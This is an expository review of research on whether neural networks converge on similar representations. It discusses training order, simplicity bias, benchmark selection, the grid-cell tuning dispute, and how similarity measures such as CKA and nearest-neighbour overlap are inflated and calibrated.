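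The skull experiment shows that the training method can change how a network represents things, but not that the standard method makes networks alike, because two networks trained that way could be fractured in unrelated ways.

### Training history

The order of the training data can also affect what a model represents. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical connection strengths. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order.

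Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched. The two networks in each matched pair still differed in their representations by 0.139 on average, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, and they gave different answers for about 3% of images. In a longer run with five pairs, the difference had not shrunk after 50,000 further training steps. It was 0.190, but five pairs are too few to establish that it was growing.

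In one control, both stages of the early training included all ten digits, upright in one stage and turned by 90 degrees in the other. The difference persisted, so it did not depend on the networks having learned separate sets of digits. In a second control, Mutlu froze the networks and trained a simple new classifier on each one's representations. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers did almost equally well. Networks with the two training histories therefore apparently contained much the same information, arranged differently.

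This is a small study of one easy dataset. The difference of 0.139 means the average similarity was 0.861, so the networks were far more alike than different. The score is also not evidence that task order matters more than a trivial change, such as shuffling the same images differently.

The effect on convergence depends on what laboratories share. Different training histories make models differ. If laboratories adopt the same sequence of training stages, they remove one source of difference, and their models could end up more alike.

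### Easy features take up most of the representation

Another tendency of training seems more likely to make models alike. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe experiments in which a network learned two unrelated features of the same input. The network could compute the easy feature, such as whether most of a row of switches are on, by adding up inputs. The hard feature depended on combinations of inputs, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. The network learned both well enough to make no errors on new examples.

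The network needed both features equally for its answers, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the network's activity and the hard one for about 5%.

Suppose a network represents each input with two numbers. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. Both features can be read perfectly from the signs, but two inputs that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart, while two that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart. An input's nearest neighbours will therefore share its easy feature. If researchers compare two models by which inputs are neighbours in each, they will mostly detect whether the models agree about the easy feature.

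Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of distortion in real comparisons. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard features, so similar representations did not reliably indicate similar computations.

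Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise mostly because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. For the two switches, a network might detect "first on, second off" and "second on, first off" separately, or detect "at least one on" and "both on". These intermediate steps group the inputs differently, so two networks can give the same answer while their internal representations have less in common.

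These findings support a version of Huh and colleagues' argument that a bias toward simple solutions makes networks' representations more alike. But the dominant features are those that are simple for a network trained this way, and they need not be the most important ones in the world or even for the network's own task.

Researchers' choices are less clearly responsible. The same bias appeared in transformers and in standard image networks, and it generally persisted with different training settings. Switching from one familiar design to another would therefore probably not remove it, and nobody knows whether a very different way of building models would. The choice of data has a clearer effect, because features that were more common in the training data took up more of the representation. Laboratories that select similar data could make the same features prominent in all their models.

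### Benchmarks choose among designs

Models can also become more alike as a group, even if no one changes any individual network, when researchers keep some designs and drop others. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 designs. Of these, 300 represent images much as people do, and the other 700 are equally useful but work differently. On a benchmark based on distinctions that matter to people, 60% of the human-like designs pass, as do 10% of the rest. Researchers then test the designs that passed on a second benchmark with the same pass rates.

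| Stage | Human-like designs | Other designs | Human-like share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After one round | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| After two rounds | 108 | 7 | 94% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of human-like designs to others by six, because 60% is six times 10%. The chance that two randomly picked designs are both human-like rises from about 9% at the start to 52% after one round and 88% after two. So this kind of selection can make models alike, and would explain how human-like aims could do so, provided that the human-like designs also represent things in similar ways.

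The result depends heavily on the gap in pass rates. If the other designs passed 50% of the time instead of 10%, the human-like share would reach only 34% after one round and 38% after two. The result also depends on the second benchmark being a new test, because if the first were repeated, every design that had passed it would pass again and the share would stay at 72%. The scattered benchmarks in company releases would weaken the effect only if they rewarded different kinds of design. The hardware lottery could filter designs in a similar way.

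The numbers here are invented. Real ones would require a record of the designs that failed, including those that researchers abandoned before publishing anything.

A benchmark can also reward a property that nobody meant to select. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) examined a score for how well a network's activity predicts recordings from the part of a mouse's brain that contains grid cells. Some networks with few grid cells scored nearly as well as other mice did. The team found that networks scored higher when their activity varied along more independent dimensions, which gives the statistical fit more signals to combine whether or not the network resembles a brain. They describe the evidence as preliminary, but a laboratory that kept the top scorers might end up with networks that share little except high-dimensional activity.

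### Tuning a network until it shows the expected pattern

Grid cells are also the subject of the best-documented dispute over whether researchers built in the representation they hoped to find. From 2018, several teams trained networks to do path integration and reported that some units behaved like grid cells. One paper, in *Nature*, described gridlike representations that "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". The result was appealing because it suggested that brains and artificial networks solve the same problem in the same way.

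Schaeffer and colleagues tested it by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the training method and many other settings, concentrating on combinations close to those that had produced grid cells before. Most of the networks learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained even one unit that passed a lenient test for grid cells.

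The format in which a network had to report its position mattered most. Networks didn't develop grid cells when they had to report plain coordinates, or when they had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells whose activity was simply strongest at one spot and faded with distance. Grid cells appeared when each place cell's activity also fell below its normal level in a ring around that spot, but only with particular versions of this pattern.

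Researchers make the moat by subtracting a wider hump from a narrow one. On a line, for instance, they might take a hump of width 1 and subtract one that is twice as wide and half as high. The strength of a wave with frequency *k* in the resulting shape is proportional to *e*^(−*k*²/2) − *e*^(−2*k*²). This is zero at *k* = 0, where the wave is flat, and greatest near *k* = 0.96, a pattern that repeats about every 6.5 units. Without the subtraction, the flat component would be the strongest, and nothing in the target would favour a repeating pattern.

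A network that learns to reproduce such targets tends to pick up their strongest wave, and combining waves of that length in several directions gives a lattice. Doubling the widths of both humps doubles the lattice's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width the researchers chose set the spacing of the grid, so that spacing can't count as a prediction about real brains. When they gave the simulated place cells varied sizes and several active spots, as real ones have, the networks still navigated well but had no grid cells.

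Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), whose work they had criticized, replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that grid cells appear robustly in exactly the conditions where their existing theory predicts them, and do not appear where it predicts they should not. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of that theory, which explains the lattice using the mathematics of pattern formation. In their view, the thousands of networks without grid cells posed no problem, because most did not meet the theory's conditions.

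Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, responded that they objected because the target put the lattice into the network while the papers' summaries credited path integration. They had never objected to tuning as such. They noted that Sorscher's own team had obtained grid cells in a simpler network that received no information about movement and so could not have been doing path integration. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that path integration produces the grids.

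They also trained networks in the range of settings where the theory predicted grid cells. The networks developed them only occasionally, and runs that differed only in their random starting point gave different results. Sorscher's team had released new code that produced lattices from simple humps, but those lattices were square. Schaeffer and colleagues then reduced dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training. The lattices disappeared, although the networks could still track their position.

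Later work supports much of the criticism without ruling out a role for path integration. *Hexagons all the way down* describes the link between path integration and grid cells in the early models as weak. It reports better grids when networks must also preserve distances, so that the distance between the vectors for two nearby positions is proportional to the distance between the positions. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* presents a network that performs path integration without grid cells, but cautions that grid cells may still perform it in animals.

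Dorrell and Whittington reject humps with moats as a realistic target because nobody has observed place cells of that shape. But they also find that the lattices of different units line up, as they do within a group of real grid cells, when the network must track its movements (path integration) as well as match the target. Without path integration, the lattices are rotated relative to one another, often by about 30 degrees.

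Researchers still disagree about tuning. A referee of Dorrell and Whittington's review objected that some models are used both to support a theory of what grid cells are for and to find the settings that produce grid cells. Doing both encourages researchers to adjust the settings until the theory appears to succeed. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they never found the need for specific settings as damning as Schaeffer and colleagues did, because it only means that the theory holds within a limited range.

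That is a fair defence of a theory about brains, as long as its supporters state the range. But it doesn't make the match good evidence of convergence. If researchers know what a grid cell looks like and keep adjusting a network until one appears, their persistence partly explains why the network resembles the brain.

The number of grid cells counted also depends on the researchers' judgement. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, one trained network had 58 gridlike units under one threshold and 542 under a looser one.

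Tuning of this kind makes published models alike in the feature researchers were looking for. It may have little effect on the similarity measures used in the debate about convergence, because they compare relations between inputs, not individual units. Rotating all of a network's vectors together, for example, would keep every distance between positions the same but mix the units so thoroughly that none looked like a grid cell. Schaeffer and colleagues expect any model that finds ripe apples in colour photographs to represent round red objects in some form, but they see no reason for its individual units to match those in a brain unless the model shares more of the brain's constraints.

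Researchers can also build in a representation deliberately and say so, as Sheppard and colleagues did when they added their extra term to get regular representations. If many laboratories adopted the term, their models might share that regularity, and someone who compared the models without knowing how they were trained could wrongly conclude that it had arisen independently in each.

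## How is similarity between models measured, and what inflates it?

The dispute over grid cells concerned individual units, but claims that models are converging rest on a single score for how similar two whole representations are. Researchers can compute this score in several ways, which sometimes give opposite answers for the same two models. Some of these scores also rise as models get bigger, even when the models have nothing in common.

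### Two ways to compare models

Researchers first choose a probe set, the inputs they will show to both models. For each model, they then build a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for every input. Each entry measures how similarly the model represents two inputs. The entry is often the dot product of the vectors that represent the two inputs, which is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

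Suppose two models represent each of the earlier photographs (a beagle, a wolf, a cat and a lawnmower) by two numbers. The first is positive for dogs and wolves, and the second is positive for grass. Model A puts more weight on the animal, and its vectors are beagle (2, 1), wolf (2, −1), cat (−2, −1) and lawnmower (−2, 1). Model B puts more weight on the grass, with beagle (1, 2), wolf (1, −2), cat (−1, −2) and lawnmower (−1, 2).

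| Photographs compared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any photograph with itself | 5 | 5 |
| Beagle and wolf | 3 | −3 |
| Cat and lawnmower | 3 | −3 |
| Beagle and lawnmower | −3 | 3 |
| Wolf and cat | −3 | 3 |
| Beagle and cat | −5 | −5 |
| Wolf and lawnmower | −5 | −5 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares the two tables as wholes. "Centred" means that researchers first subtract the average vector from every vector. (Here the average is already zero.) If *K*ᵢⱼ is model A's entry for photographs *i* and *j*, and *L*ᵢⱼ is model B's, then

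CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all sixteen entries, so each pair of different photographs counts twice. The result is 128 / √(272 × 272), or 0.47. A score of 1 would mean one table was a scaled copy of the other.

The other measure is the average fraction of shared neighbours, known as the mutual nearest-neighbour score. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) are the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the two models, and there are *n* inputs, the score is

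(1/*n*) Σ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 1, model A pairs the beagle with the wolf and the cat with the lawnmower. Model B pairs the beagle with the lawnmower and the wolf with the cat. None of the four items has the same partner in both models, so the score is 0.

Each measure misses some differences between models. CKA doesn't change if all of a model's vectors are rotated together or enlarged by the same factor, which is usually what researchers want. It also gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* by deleting directions from a layer's representation, starting with those that varied least. They had to delete almost all of them before CKA showed a difference as large as the usual one between two networks trained from different random starts.

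Koepke and colleagues found much the same when they compared an image model with a language model. Three directions accounted for about 30% of the variation in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA, and adding all the other directions changed the CKA score by only 0.01. They also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. The RSA score was 0.75 for the top three directions but 0.55 for the full representations, so the models differed in a good deal of detail that barely affected CKA.

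The neighbour score does not reflect distances or anything beyond the *k*th neighbour. If a third model used 1.1 where model A uses 2, every photograph would keep its nearest neighbour, and the score between the third model and model A would be a perfect 1. But in the third model, the beagle would be nearly as close to the lawnmower as to the wolf. CKA would fall, but only to 0.90.

### Wider models score higher by chance

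The two models agree slightly less than chance would predict, even though their CKA of 0.47 looks like moderate agreement. The chance level is 0.49, the average CKA over all 24 ways of assigning model B's four vectors to the photographs, including the correct one.

The score is high mainly because each photograph is similar to itself. The four self-comparisons contribute 100 of the 128 in the formula's numerator, and would do so however the photographs were matched. Self-comparisons make up a smaller share of the similarity matrix when there are more photographs, but they matter more when the vectors are longer. Two unrelated vectors of several thousand numbers are usually almost at right angles, so their dot product is small compared with the dot product of either vector with itself. The similarity matrices of two very wide random representations therefore both have large numbers on the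 diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which raises their CKA score.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder. Shi and colleagues give the exact average that CKA takes when inputs are mismatched at random:

chance CKA = √(*P*ᴬ × *P*ᴮ) / (*n* − 1)

*P* is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions a representation uses. It equals the square of the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. For each toy model, *P* is 20² / 272, or 1.47, and dividing by 3 gives the 0.49 found above.

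For random vectors of *d* numbers that vary equally in every direction, the formula gives about *d* / (*n* + *d*). In the image-and-caption test that Huh and colleagues used, vectors ranged from 192 to 8,192 numbers. With *n* = 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations would score about 0.16 at the smallest width and about 0.89 at the largest. Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score, but a wider model can still score higher just because it is wider.

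Experiments confirm the problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared one table of random numbers with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns, and found that CKA depended heavily on the number of columns. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that CKA rose when noise was added to a language model's representations, and when the items were shuffled so that they no longer corresponded. Both papers recommend a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out comparisons of each item with itself and averages zero for unrelated representations.

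Width also inflates the similarity score when the representations really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for pairs of representations that share part of their signal. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

The neighbour score largely escapes this problem. Its chance level is *k* / (*n* − 1), whatever the width of the models.

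### Deeper models offer more layers to choose from

A network computes its output in stages called layers, and each layer has its own representation of the input. Because nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, researchers often compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the highest score.

Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers between them, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Suppose chance scores average 0.10 and typically vary by 0.01, and each pair is an independent draw. The highest of 144 scores would average about 0.126, and the highest of 2,304 about 0.135. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real number of independent draws is smaller. The increase is modest, but it always favours deeper models, and it adds to the effect of width because deeper models are usually wider too. Gröger and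 colleagues found this increase in sets of purely random layers, where the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers per model than with two.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any similarity score. For a vision model and a language model, it goes as follows.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, using the correct match between images and captions, and keep the highest.
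2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner. Use the same shuffle for every layer, repeat the whole search and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times. The results show how high the best score tends to be when nothing matches.
4. Put the real score in with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold.
5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by one minus the threshold. If the result is negative, record zero.

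For example, with a real score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.29. Perfect agreement still scores 1, and any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. Repeating the search in step 2 is essential, because when Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, deeper models still scored higher.

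They applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of test as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated the correlation (from −1 to 1) between the score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
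| Hundred nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Convergence means that similarity between models rises with their ability. Calibration removed much of this trend in CKA but left it almost unchanged in the neighbour measures. The models still have some overall structure in common, since all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. Different models seem to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. A version of CKA that counts only very near pairs gave raw scores close to 1, but calibration reduced most of them to about zero.

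Maria Brbić calls the MIT group's response to the findings very constructive in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work was done. The hypothesis is also compatible with the MIT group's, since models that agreed on everything would agree on neighbours too.

### Is the surviving agreement really local?

Two later papers dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum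 spanning tree, and counts the links that both models' trees share.

This overlap also rose with ability and remained after calibration. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. When a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's credit to roughly a third, the tree score fell to 35% of its original value and the neighbour score to 39%. They conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

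However, the tree is a weaker test of global structure than it appears. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and text models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score, which would explain why the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.968) across the 204 pairs in the study by You and colleagues.

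Shi and colleagues have a separate objection to the calibrated CKA results. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance CKA, even if the real agreement is in other layers. If the highest chance CKA grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each language model, the trend kept its direction after calibration.

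This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as settled, but it doesn't fully explain the loss. Debiased CKA has an average chance score of zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect its trend, yet Gröger and colleagues found that the trend vanished.

Koepke and colleagues question whether the similarity measured this way is really local. They kept the same 1,024 test items and enlarged only the pool of candidate neighbours, to as many as 15 million captioned images. With 1,024 candidates, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection. For a photograph of a car, they may be the few other vehicles available, and two models can agree on them because there are no better matches. With millions of candidates, the models can reasonably disagree, because an image model can find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same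 make of car.

| Candidates | Agreement on ten neighbours | Chance level | Agreement divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | about 14 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | about 12,000 |

Agreement in the larger collection is far higher relative to chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance, which fits the chance level for one million candidates. They argue that this ratio is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail. An overlap of under 1% can be well above chance but still far from convergence.

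Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering the closest 1%. Among 15 million candidates, that means 150,000 neighbours, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models also disappeared with ten neighbours among a million candidates and came back with 10,000. On this view, the "local" agreement that survives calibration is agreement about coarse categories.

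Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues make the same point, and their conclusion depends on it. A growing collection also doesn't have to reduce agreement this much. For pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell by at most half as the collection grew to a million, while between image and text models it fell about fiftyfold over the full range.

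Comparing images with text is also harder because a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a language model write captions of around 500 words. Agreement was higher overall but still fell as the collection grew. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Poor captions therefore account for some of the gap, but apparently not most of it.

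### Why do untrained networks look so similar?

Usama and Chang's comparison of language models, in which untrained networks had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), needs the same scrutiny because it used ordinary CKA, without debiasing or calibration, on 800 reasoning problems. Ordinary CKA is most inflated when each vector contains more numbers than there are problems. That was probably the case here, since language models of this size typically have vectors of several thousand numbers. Training can also change how many directions a representation uses, and therefore the chance score, which could explain part of the difference between 0.864 and 0.612.

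Chance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the untrained networks did group many of the same problems together. Usama and Chang also compared the five nearest neighbours of each problem and found an overlap of 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, compared with about 0.006 expected by chance.

They probably did so because the problems were already similar in obvious ways. Two questions that share many words are alike before any network processes them, and a network with random connections will often keep them close. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), shows this with image networks. Two untrained networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the score for a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. When Cui and colleagues adjusted for the similarity of the raw images,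 the untrained pair's score fell to 0.43, well below the trained pair's.

Null calibration would not remove this effect. Shuffling breaks the match between the raw inputs as well as between the representations, so any similarity the networks inherit from the inputs still counts as real similarity between the networks. Gröger and colleagues got a calibrated score of zero when they gave the same inputs to unrelated random networks, but those inputs were random numbers, which presumably contained no groups of similar items for the networks to preserve.

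The 800 problems came in equal numbers from four benchmarks, whose different formats make the problems easy to group by benchmark. If two networks only sorted the problems this way, their five nearest neighbours would overlap by about 0.025. The measured overlap was 0.592, so it must reflect finer resemblances between problems, such as shared words or similar length.

Usama and Chang may be right that architecture explains the similarity, but they tested only transformers, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the inputs. A better test would add untrained networks with a different architecture, such as recurrent networks. If these were as similar to the transformers as the transformers were to one another, the inputs would be the more likely cause.

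The result also doesn't show that the similarity of trained models is left over from before training, because training might erase the original similarity and create a new one. Comparing a network with its own untrained state is more informative. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that the first layer of an image network can have a CKA of nearly 1 with its untrained version, even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues earlier found a value slightly above 0.8. These figures also come from ordinary CKA, and they apply to the layer nearest the input, where one would expect the least change. An older study that used a different measure on whole networks found only moderate or low similarity.

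Similarity also depends on depth in the language models. In a separate analysis, Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.875 between trained models in the layers before the researchers could detect whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Trained models were therefore about as similar in the earlier layers as untrained ones. Much of the drop in similarity that comes with training may reflect differences in how models turn a question into an answer.

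### What is left for research habits to explain

Raw scores overstate the similarity that sociological bias might explain. Some of the rise in CKA with model size comes from longer vectors and a wider choice of layers, and can be explained without the structure of the world or researchers' habits. After calibration, image and text models still agree on which items are neighbours, mostly at the level of broad categories, but calibration can't show whether this agreement comes from the world, the corpus or shared design choices.

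Researchers also share ways of measuring similarity. Gröger and colleagues reached different conclusions from You and colleagues, but both teams followed Huh and colleagues in testing 204 pairs from the same families of models on 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. Both agree that neighbour overlap rises with ability, but because they used the same setup, this is closer to a repeated analysis than to independent confirmation, and other images and captions might give a different result.

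The popularity of CKA raises a similar concern. Kornblith and colleagues recommended it partly because it rates networks trained from different random starts as similar, which they thought a good measure should do. The check is reasonable, since a measure that can't match networks differing only in their random start is of little use. But it favours measures that give high similarity scores, and Ding and colleagues' deletions show that CKA can miss large changes.

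These habits could hide the differences that a study of sociological bias would look for. Suppose two laboratories with different research traditions built models that agreed on broad categories but organized the items within each category differently. CKA would depend mostly on the few directions that separate the categories, and a test that compares each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items would rarely detect anything finer than the categories. Both measures would make the models look more alike than they are.

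## What happens when one design choice is varied at a time?

If a shared design choice makes models alike, then changing only that choice should change how alike they are. Retraining hundreds of networks to test this would be expensive, so researchers usually compare groups of existing models that differ in one respect and match in the others. Mahner and colleagues did this with 162 vision models.

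Ninety-nine of these were convolutional networks (such as ResNets), which scan an image with small filters. Another 51 were vision transformers, nine were MLP-Mixers (a simpler design that uses neither filters nor attention), and three were hybrids. Some were trained on labelled photographs, some on photographs with captions and some on photographs alone, and one was untrained.

### Splitting similarity into dimensions

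Mahner and colleagues showed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded each model's representations from the layer just before the output. For each model, they then computed the similarity of every pair of photographs as *e*^(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two photographs' vectors. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. They set σ, which controls how fast the similarity falls, separately for each model.

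An overall score would show how much two models agree but not what they agree about. So the team split each model's similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a loading of zero or more, and two photographs are similar to the extent that they load on the same dimensions:

similarity of *i* and *j* ≈ Σ *W*ᵢₖ*W*ⱼₖ

Here *W*ᵢₖ is the loading of photograph *i* on dimension *k*, and the sum runs over all 50 dimensions. Suppose two dimensions were enough for the beagle, the wolf, the cat and the lawnmower.

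| Photograph | "Dog-like" | "Grassy" |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Lawnmower | 0 | 2 |

The beagle's similarity to the wolf is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, and its similarity to the lawnmower is 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The wolf and the lawnmower have a similarity of 0. Real similarities lie between 0 and 1, so real loadings are smaller. The method starts with only the similarities and searches for loadings that reproduce them. People then try to name the dimensions.

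To compare two models, the team paired each dimension in one with a single dimension in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement. The agreement between two lists of loadings is the square of their dot product, divided by the product of their sums of squares. If another model's grassy dimension had loadings of 2, 0, 0 and 2, its agreement with the grassy dimension in the table would be 6² / (5 × 8) = 0.90. Its agreement with the dog-like dimension would still be 4² / (9 × 8) = 0.22, because loadings are never negative and unrelated lists overlap by chance. The team used null calibration to remove this chance overlap. A dimension's universality is its average calibrated agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

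Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and trained models averaged 0.196. Splitting the same model's similarities twice, from different starting points, typically gives an agreement of only 0.84, so a score of 1 is not achievable. The trained models' average is still well below 0.84, which means they share only part of their structure.

People recognized a pattern more often in the universal dimensions, those shared across models. Online raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Among the most universal, 80% grouped photographs by a concept such as food or animals, sometimes together with a visual feature. The less universal dimensions still mattered, because removing one damaged the reconstruction of a model's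 similarities as much, on average, as removing a universal one.

### The matched comparisons

Mahner and colleagues averaged the 50 scores of each model and compared models in matched groups.

| What differed | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs | Not significant |
| Task | 23 ResNets with the same design and images | Large |
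| Method of learning without labels | 10 ResNets trained on ImageNet | Not significant after correction |
| Use of captions | 9 vision transformers trained on the same images | Not significant |
| Size of ImageNet version | 6 trained on the standard version, 6 on a larger one | None visible |
| Captioned web dataset | 7 networks with the same design and objective | Very small |
| Subject of the photographs | 4 networks with the same design and objective | Lowest for faces, highest for varied objects |

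The architecture comparison included 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, six MLP-Mixers and three hybrids. Architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in universality, but the 95% confidence interval reached 29%, so the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly substantial one.

The training task had a much clearer effect. The team used 25 networks that other researchers had trained on the same images for different tasks, then left out two that were alone in their category. Task type accounted for about 60% of the variation among the remaining 23. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, while those trained on tasks that concern the flat image, such as removing visual noise, had the least universal ones. The averages for the task types ranged only from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the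 full set. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the tasks, but the images could be partly responsible, since all 25 networks also learned from the same collection.

The other two comparisons of objectives were inconclusive. Among the ten ResNets that learned without labels, those trained by contrastive methods scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the rest, a very large gap. Among the nine transformers, the choice between learning from images, from images with captions or from both accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation. Neither result was significant once the team corrected for running several tests. With groups this small, a real effect would have to be enormous to reach significance, so these comparisons don't show that the objective is unimportant.

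The training data seemed to matter less, at least among large and varied datasets. The seven networks in the web-data comparison were versions of CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Their universality scores varied less than those of seven models drawn at random from the full set. But the random models also differed in architecture and objective, so they would be expected to vary more than models that differed only in data. The datasets were also similar, since all seven were web-scale collections of captioned images, and two pairs were smaller and larger versions of the same collection.

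Networks trained on narrower data scored lower. Of four networks with the same design and objective, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on scenes 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects 0.102 and 0.106. This is only suggestive, because there was one network for each dataset and the datasets differed in size. The test photographs also showed everyday objects, which put the face network at a disadvantage.

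More accurate models were no more universal. Universality had a correlation of −0.04 with accuracy on ImageNet and 0.08 with model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that models become more alike as they improve, because Huh and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while universality averages a model's agreement with both strong and weak models. Strong models could agree closely among themselves and still have ordinary averages.

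### Averages can hide camps

The same problem affects the comparison of architectures. Suppose twenty models fall into two groups of ten, and agreement between two models is 0.4 if they are in the same group and 0.1 if they are not. Each model's average agreement with the others is then (9 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1) / 19, or about 0.24, whichever group it belongs to. A test for differences in the average would find none, even though agreement is four times as high within groups as between them.

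Real camps are rarely the same size. In the set of 162, convolutional networks outnumber transformers about two to one, so sharply separated camps should have given convolutional networks the higher average. There was no clear difference, which is evidence against camps as sharp as those in the example but doesn't rule out milder ones.

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 vision models, all trained on the standard version of ImageNet, so the training images could not explain any difference between them. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then tested whether models were more alike within families than across them.

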